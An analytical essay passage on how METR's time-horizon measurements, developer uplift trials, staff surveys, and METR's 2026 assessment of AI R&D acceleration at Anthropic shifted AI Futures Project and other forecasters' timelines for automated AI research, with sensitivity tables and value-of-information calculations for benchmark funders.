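| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

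The top of the last interval is more than twelve times the bottom. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR marked all readings above 16 hours as unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

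### The April 2026 update

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publish dates for the arrival of an "automated coder". They define its arrival as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

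Kokotajlo and Lifland had previously put the current doubling time of METR's horizon at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. They cited the steeper trend on METR's new tasks, new models that kept up the fast growth seen since 2024, and their own further analysis of the data. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update also cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion nine months after release.

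The forecasters didn't say how many months each reason moved their forecasts, but a rough estimate is possible. If nothing else changes, shortening the doubling time shortens the remaining wait in the same proportion. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's old median was about 43 months away. Reducing the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 cuts that wait by 27%, or about 12 months of the roughly 17-month total shift. Lifland's old median was about 70 months away, and his smaller revision to the doubling time accounts for about 13 months of a roughly 20-month shift. On this estimate, about two-thirds of each shift came from the doubling time, and most of that from METR's data.

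Kokotajlo's lower requirement can account for most of the rest of the shift in his forecast. Requiring a horizon of one year instead of three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. The update mentions no change to Lifland's requirement, so his remaining seven months must have another explanation, most likely that the newest models started from a higher horizon than he had expected. Neither forecaster tied a change in any parameter to revenue, so revenue seems to have made them more confident in the new dates without changing the dates much.

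Impressions of Opus 4.6 and METR's data are partly overlapping evidence. METR's 12-hour estimate for the model was one of the new points on the trend, and Kokotajlo's impressions of the same model then led him to lower the requirement. Using a model reveals things that a benchmark score leaves out, but a forecaster who counts both in full risks counting some of the same ability twice.

The history of *AI 2027* is a reason not to overstate the graph's influence on timelines. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of the method, calls METR's benchmark the main input to that scenario's timelines forecast. Yet one of the scenario's authors has said that the group formed its views on timelines, and mostly finished writing, before the graph appeared, so the graph didn't cause those views. These accounts can both be true, because the published calculation used METR's trend to support dates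 the group already believed. In that case, the measurement had almost no forecast value for the group, even if the graph later persuaded many of their readers.

### Other forecasters

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, describes how she came to raise her forecast. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest task horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and by early March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

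Twelve hours is only half of Cotra's original median, so her revision came mostly from the pace of growth. With ten months left, a 12-hour horizon would reach about 60 hours at the growth rate since 2023, and nearly 130 at the rate since 2024. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally and gave more weight to the individual results, in which Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She also cited agents that had written a C compiler and ported a large game, work that would take a person weeks or months.

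Task-horizon measurements can show a faster trend and still make the most extreme scenario less likely. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought they might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. The best models were far short of that. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before but that no very large jump had occurred.

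All of these forecasters follow METR closely, so they probably changed their forecasts more than most people who make predictions about AI. Cotra's forecast was about the benchmark itself, so raising it from 24 hours to 100 doesn't imply any particular change in when she expects AI to automate research.

### What the forecast is most sensitive to

With a constant doubling time D, a model with horizon h reaches a required horizon R after a wait of:

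T = D × log2(R / h)

Suppose the best 80% horizon is one hour, close to that of Opus 4.6, and an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching it takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months per doubling. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following waits.

| Assumption changed | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 44 months |
| The current horizon is two hours, not one | 40 months |
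| The requirement is three years, not one | 50 months |
| The doubling time is five months, not four | 55 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 27 months |

A twofold error in a model's horizon moves the forecast date by only one doubling time, but a one-month error in the doubling time moves it by 11 months, because the error applies to every doubling. Even the wide interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans just 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months in the forecast date.

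The last row matters most and is the hardest to measure. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, and the first takes D, the wait for n doublings is D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r). With D at four months and r at 0.9, the wait stays below 40 months, however long the required task. One argument for expecting such acceleration is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. One of the original paper's main authors, discussing the method's limits for METR, accepts that this is a good argument but notes that there is little data on how strong the effect will be. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing this parameter alone can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

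New readings will be slow to show whether the task horizon is doubling at a steady rate or speeding up. From the same starting point, steady doubling every four months gives 3 doublings in the first year, while a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last gives 3.4. The resulting horizons differ by a factor of 1.3, well within METR's usual error of a factor of about two in either direction. After two years they differ by a factor of more than six, which METR could detect if it had long enough tasks. But by then the faster forecast puts the automated coder only three months away. A funder who paid for two more years of readings could learn which forecast was right too late for most decisions that depend on it.

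METR can't determine the required horizon from its graph either. Its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long projects involve working with others. None of its tasks have the AI go back and forth with a person, so it's unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with or without a manager's feedback. Cotra suggests that the concept may stop making sense for very long tasks. People divide a year-long software project into pieces that take weeks, so an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by splitting them up. She doubts this will work completely, because dividing the work well is itself a long task.

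### Few long tasks, and why the slope might survive

*How to game the METR plot* argues that forecasters drew large conclusions from very few tasks. Progress in 2025 took place at horizons between one and four hours, where METR's original set had just 14 tasks. The January 2026 revision added tasks, but people were timed on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The original author conceded that the small number of tasks, though fine at first, was becoming a problem.

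With so few tasks, reasonable choices in the analysis change the estimated horizons a lot. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model did very well on five public AI research tasks. Doing better on short tasks can even lower a model's horizon, because it makes the fitted curve steeper. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

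METR replies that the slope matters more than any single reading. If all the human times were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length change the slope, but METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, only 12 of those doublings would be real, and a measured doubling time of seven months would actually be about 7.6 months.

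An independent check, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the final results. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. There was not enough data to test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

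The reply is much weaker for the recent trend, which is the one that moved the April 2026 forecasts. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 12 in about a year, or 3.6 doublings of about 3.3 months each. If METR overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the one-hour tasks, only 2.6 of those doublings were real and each took 4.6 months. Over the 11 doublings to a one-year horizon, the difference adds up to 14 months.

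An error of that size is plausible. METR found that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true task length, and that estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's Tom Cunningham has also raised the problem of the missing human times, which could lead forecasters to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Timing more people on long tasks would be expensive, but it would address the weakest part of the evidence for the faster trend.

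Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem with the slope. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI and compared it with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, which makes it hard to say whether progress is exponential.

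Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizon grew exponentially, and their finding doesn't account for the most recent growth. The easy stretch covers most of the increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon then rose from 1 hour to 12 on tasks whose difficulty increases steadily with length. The recent doublings therefore seem to reflect more progress than the earlier ones, but they also depend on the least reliable task times.

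### Whether the tasks resemble the work

A forecast of automated research also assumes that progress on METR's tasks carries over to real research. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. But METR also found exponential growth in other domains, so a domain with shorter horizons might follow the same path some years later. At four months per doubling, a horizon 100 times shorter is about 27 months behind.

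*The "Length" of "Horizons"* questions whether time is a sensible measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The essay also objects, more practically, that METR's tasks are precisely specified and a program can check the answers. Companies can train AI on this kind of task, so scores may rise faster than ability at work where nobody knows in advance what a solution looks like.

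In the discussion that followed, a defender of the method pointed out that METR had found similar trends on messier and tidier tasks. If so, messiness lowers the time horizon at any given date but doesn't change how quickly it doubles. But few of METR's original tasks were very messy, so the comparison provides little evidence about open-ended research.

By November 2026 critics could cite the companies' internal data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. On its own, that gap would delay the April 2026 forecasts but not overturn them. Naam's stronger claim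 is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A slower rate would lengthen every later doubling, although four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. Naam also discusses objections to the comparison, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that the index may be a poor guide to time horizons.

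METR's November update added open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results on the new tasks. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

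## How measures of AI's effect on research speed moved forecasts

A measurement is close to a forecast when a forecaster needs few guesses to get from one to the other. Time horizons are not very close to a forecast of automated AI research, because forecasters still have to guess how long a horizon would be enough to automate it. A measurement of how much AI is speeding up that research now would be closer. Several groups tried to measure this in 2025 and 2026, using trials, surveys and finally an assessment inside Anthropic. That assessment moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts by about a year or more within a week of its publication.

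### From time horizons to coding uplift

In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland, joined by Brendan Halstead, stopped relying mainly on the time horizon to forecast when their automated coder would arrive. They gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They thought they could estimate the required uplift more confidently than the required horizon, and that steady exponential growth was a safer assumption for uplift than for the horizon. They conceded that the time horizon is easier to measure.

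Their simplest model has three parameters. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model follows the gain, which is uplift minus one, and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and D is the doubling time of the gain, the wait is:

T = D × log2((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028, almost the same as the mid-2028 median he published in April.

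| Assumption changed | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | 25 months |
| The gain doubles every 3.6 months, not 5 | 15 months |
| Uplift today is 4, not 2 | 13 months |
| Uplift today is 1.2, not 2 | 33 months |
| Uplift today is 1.04, not 2 | 44 months |

The required uplift has little effect on the forecast. Even using the figure of 32 from the project's full model adds less than four months. Today's uplift has a much larger effect, especially when it is small, because an uplift of 1.2 is a 20% gain, five times the 4% gain at 1.04. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, which was based on a METR trial, as something like a lower bound and weighed it against an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. The new method addressed the question more directly, but it depended on today's uplift, which nobody had measured well.

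The doubling time was also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model was above the company's long-run trend, and then to 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers. He found it encouraging that forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates. But he had chosen the parameters for all three himself, and the group admitted that its existing views might have influenced its choices.

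### Trials that lost their control group

Randomised trials should give the most trustworthy evidence on uplift, and METR has run two with programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

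Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. After reading a detailed description of the study, economics experts predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these five were specific to the setting, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general.

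A 19% slowdown is an uplift of about 0.84, and the three-parameter model can't extrapolate from an uplift below 1. The more lasting lesson for forecasters was that self-reports can overstate uplift. The programmers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, which is about 1.5 times the measured figure.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates unreliable. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One person completed none of the tasks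 assigned to be done without AI.

The trial therefore lost some of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial "now unreliable", although METR believes that the newer tools do speed programmers up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated a 20% speedup, using assumptions deliberately chosen to produce a high estimate. Even that is an uplift of no more than 1.25, well below the 2 that Kokotajlo assumed for AI companies some months later.

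This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout. The second design would stop participants from holding back tasks, but its results would depend more on who agreed to take part. The first trial took about 490 hours of programmers' time, or roughly $74,000 in pay, and repeating it now would probably cost more per hour.

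### Surveys of people who use AI

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them, which didn't require anyone to give up AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question about value. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build by hand but isn't very important. For forecasting research progress, the increase in value is more relevant than the increase in speed.

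Respondents estimated that the value multiplier had risen from 1.3 to 2 in the year before the survey, so the gain (the multiplier minus 1) had doubled about every seven months. If coding uplift grew at that rate, Kokotajlo's wait would be 29 months instead of 21. Respondents expected the multiplier to reach only 2.5 by March 2027, which would be even slower growth.

METR had several reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

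Anthropic has surveyed the people whose speed matters most to these forecasts. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a thread that the forum user wunan reposted. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also found that engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

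Two rough corrections bring these numbers closer together. If Anthropic's staff overstated their uplift by as much as METR's programmers did, the poll's 4 becomes 2.7. If coding is half of research work, eight times as much code might yield √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The agreement may be luck, because the first correction is based on programmers using much older models and the second counts every line of AI-written code as equally useful.

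METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February risk report. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Greenblatt estimated the uplift at about 1.55x and thought 4x very unlikely. If a better survey convinced him that it was 4x, his median forecast of the time until an automated coder would fall from 4 years to about 1.3. He defined a 4x uplift as AI helping as much as if everyone did everything four times faster, including thinking and attending meetings. That would be worth much more than having four times as many staff.

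Anthropic's poll had little forecast value for Greenblatt because he couldn't tell what the respondents meant by productivity. A careful survey of the same staff might have had a lot of forecast value. Surveys are also cheap; METR, for example, paid its 349 respondents about $49,000 in total.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more direct evidence when it assessed, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. The work took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa notes in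 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR studied scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

The main published measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable modelling choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty varies, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

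Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier performance, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Understating the earlier performance would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Such a jump would be little help in predicting future progress. He thinks this explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are included.

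Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

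Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause, according to Brinsa. One researcher told METR that people now tried many experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls very little weight.

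Readers can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists some of what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence.

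### How far forecasters moved

Five days later, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, which was the most aggressive.

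They now mainly forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029, and the other authors expected it later. All of them now thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They named METR's report as the biggest single influence.

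They checked the new forecast with several methods.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research judgement at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid 2028 |
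| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they draw on much of the same evidence from one company. The last method is the least reassuring because it keeps only simulated futures in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, and Kokotajlo's version of the model had produced very few of those. If METR is right, the model may have had an error that discarding simulated futures can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion.

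In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update about AI risk in the past couple of years. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. She argued that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, whose growth hadn't accelerated, so algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times.

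Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to double or triple that rate. Cotra raised her estimate to about 10 times, because easier discoveries come first and the faster pace had already lasted for months. She noted that this was close to the 12 times in the Slack polls, though the polls are too informal to add much support.

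Greenblatt's April model gives a lower figure for the same doubling. It attributes two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If L is how many times faster researchers work, then:

speed of overall progress = (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

Doubling overall progress requires an uplift, L, of about 5.3. In the August three-parameter model, an uplift of 5.3 implies an automated coder in about 11 months, and an uplift of 10 implies one in about 5 months. Both estimates may be too long, because coding uplift is probably higher than uplift across all research work. Even forecasters who fully accept METR's estimate have to convert it into an uplift, and their choice of conversion can move the forecast date by half a year.

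In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after automation. METR's result counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would eventually cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson considered the moderate view plausible and was less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

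Mowshowitz barely changed his forecast because he had already expected something similar. He pointed out that an Anthropic document published six weeks earlier had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thought the finding was significant but cautioned that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, as it does for time horizons.

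### Surprise, closeness and access

The result changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts so much partly because it was so surprising. Someone who gave it a 4% chance would gain 4.6 bits from learning that it was true. Before the assessment, however, that person's expected forecast value from learning whether the speedup had reached 1.7 was only 0.24 bits, even if METR could settle the question perfectly. That is slightly less than the value of the regulator's imperfect test at a prior of 0.20. A funder who trusted Kokotajlo's model would have had little reason to expect such a large update.

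A funder who thought the model was overconfident would have expected more. But judging inside audits by this one would still overstate their value, because an audit that found no acceleration would have changed few forecasts and attracted less attention.

The assessment also estimated something much closer to what forecasters were predicting than the earlier evidence did. Forecasters no longer had to work out how a programmer's time savings would affect research output, then how research output would affect AI progress. METR had estimated the overall speedup directly, although it still had to judge how much of that speedup came from AI.

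This closeness depended more on access to Anthropic's records than on money. METR's team spent about 1,100 hours on the work. At $150 an hour, that would cost $165,000, a little over twice what METR paid the programmers in its first trial. A funder could easily afford that but couldn't make Anthropic grant access.

### Updating on evidence that readers can't see

A reader who can't see the redacted evidence has to treat METR's conclusion like the result of a test with unknown error rates. Suppose the reader gives a 4% chance that AI has already made progress at least 1.7 times as fast. If METR is ten times as likely to conclude this when it is true as when it is false, the reader should move to 29%. For the reader to reach 50%, METR would have to be 24 times as likely. The last method in the AI Futures Project's table keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate, so it shows what follows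 if METR is right, without discounting for the chance that it is wrong.

METR is a credible source here because it controlled its own methods and conclusions and, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic's private figures gave this view some support. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the speedup below 2 in the public version of its August risk report, but in the private version it gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the speedup might plausibly be higher.

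There are also reasons to be cautious about the estimate. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It isn't obvious which way these pressures would push the estimate. Rapid acceleration may worry regulators but also appeal to investors, and Anthropic had just filed to go public.

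The evidence for the acceleration also justifies a larger update than the evidence for its cause. Every published estimate of the acceleration is above 1, although the lowest is only 1.1. The claim that AI caused 80% of it is METR's subjective guess, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess. If the true acceleration were 1.4, as the data from all developers suggest, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be a speedup of about 1.3. That is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected, so it would give him little reason to change his forecast.

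A second evaluator with access to the same records could help readers decide how much to trust METR. If the two worked separately, their agreement would be strong evidence that METR had interpreted the data correctly. It would be weaker evidence about Anthropic as a whole, because both would depend on what the company chose to show them. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report and everything else the company knows on the subject. That would address both the risk that METR misread the data and the risk that Anthropic withheld relevant records.

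## What a new measurement adds to what would be known anyway

Forecasters and officials will see a good deal of evidence about AI whether or not a funder pays for a particular measurement. The funder can take credit only for the difference the measurement makes, which is its counterfactual information. If V(E) is the value of having evidence E, for a forecast or for a decision, then the counterfactual information from a new measurement M is:

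V(E and M) − V(E)

This is the marginal value that Amin and colleagues defined. Here E covers everything people will know by the time they need the result, including the results of tests already under way and of benchmarks that somebody else would have funded.

### How overlap shrinks the value of a second test

The regulator who gives a 0.20 probability to a dangerous capability has a test worth 4, and a funder offers a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, having both lowers the expected cost from 8 with neither test to 3.76. The pair is worth 4.24, so the second test adds only 0.24. It changes the choice only when the first test is negative and the second is positive. The probability of the capability is then 0.31, not far above the 0.25 at which safeguards become worth requiring, so switching saves little.

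Suppose the tests overlap, perhaps because they share questions. With probability c, the second test repeats the first test's result, and otherwise it gives an independent one. The correlation between their errors is then c.

| Correlation between errors | Decision value added (prior 0.20) | Decision value added (prior 0.02) | Forecast value added (prior 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.16 bits |
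| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

At the 0.02 prior, the regulator needs two positive results to justify safeguards, and the second positive adds less evidence as the correlation between the tests grows. Above a correlation of 0.36, even two positives aren't enough, so the second test has no value for the decision.

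Running more tests adds little information if their errors are strongly correlated. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of overlapping sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If k estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, together they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With ρ at 0.5, ten estimates are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and the total stays below two however many are added.

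### How far benchmark scores move together

Researchers can estimate how much real benchmarks overlap by checking whether the benchmarks rank AI models in the same order. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Funding a test in a new subject, rather than one that existing benchmarks already cover, therefore reduces the overlap only slightly.

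*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured more directly how much one benchmark adds to the others. It covered 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. A single component accounted for 79% of the variation in all the scores. Zhu then tried to predict each of the four professional benchmarks without using its own scores. Release timing and model scale explained 46% of the variation, the average of the other eleven scores explained 77%, and three factors summarizing those scores explained 81%. The other eleven scores therefore leave about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and some of that is noise. But the eleven include the other three professional benchmarks, so the first benchmark of this kind probably added more.

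Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from general progress. Newer models beat older ones on almost everything, so two benchmarks will agree closely if the models span several years. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for half the variation in the dominant factor. A funder who wants to know whether a test separates this year's models should calculate correlations among only those models.

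Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, studied 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial reasoning and robotics. They measured a benchmark's uniqueness as 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in its scores that the other eleven predict. Uniqueness ranged from 0.27 to 0.68. They also built a smaller set by repeatedly adding the benchmark that best combined a wide spread of scores with new information. Four benchmarks kept 78.5% of the value of all twelve. Where2Place had the second-widest spread, but the procedure passed over it three times because a near-duplicate was already in the set. Funders could apply the same procedure to grant proposals, with existing benchmarks as the starting set.

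### What the Epoch Capabilities Index captures

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges benchmark scores with a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the available scores, so it can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

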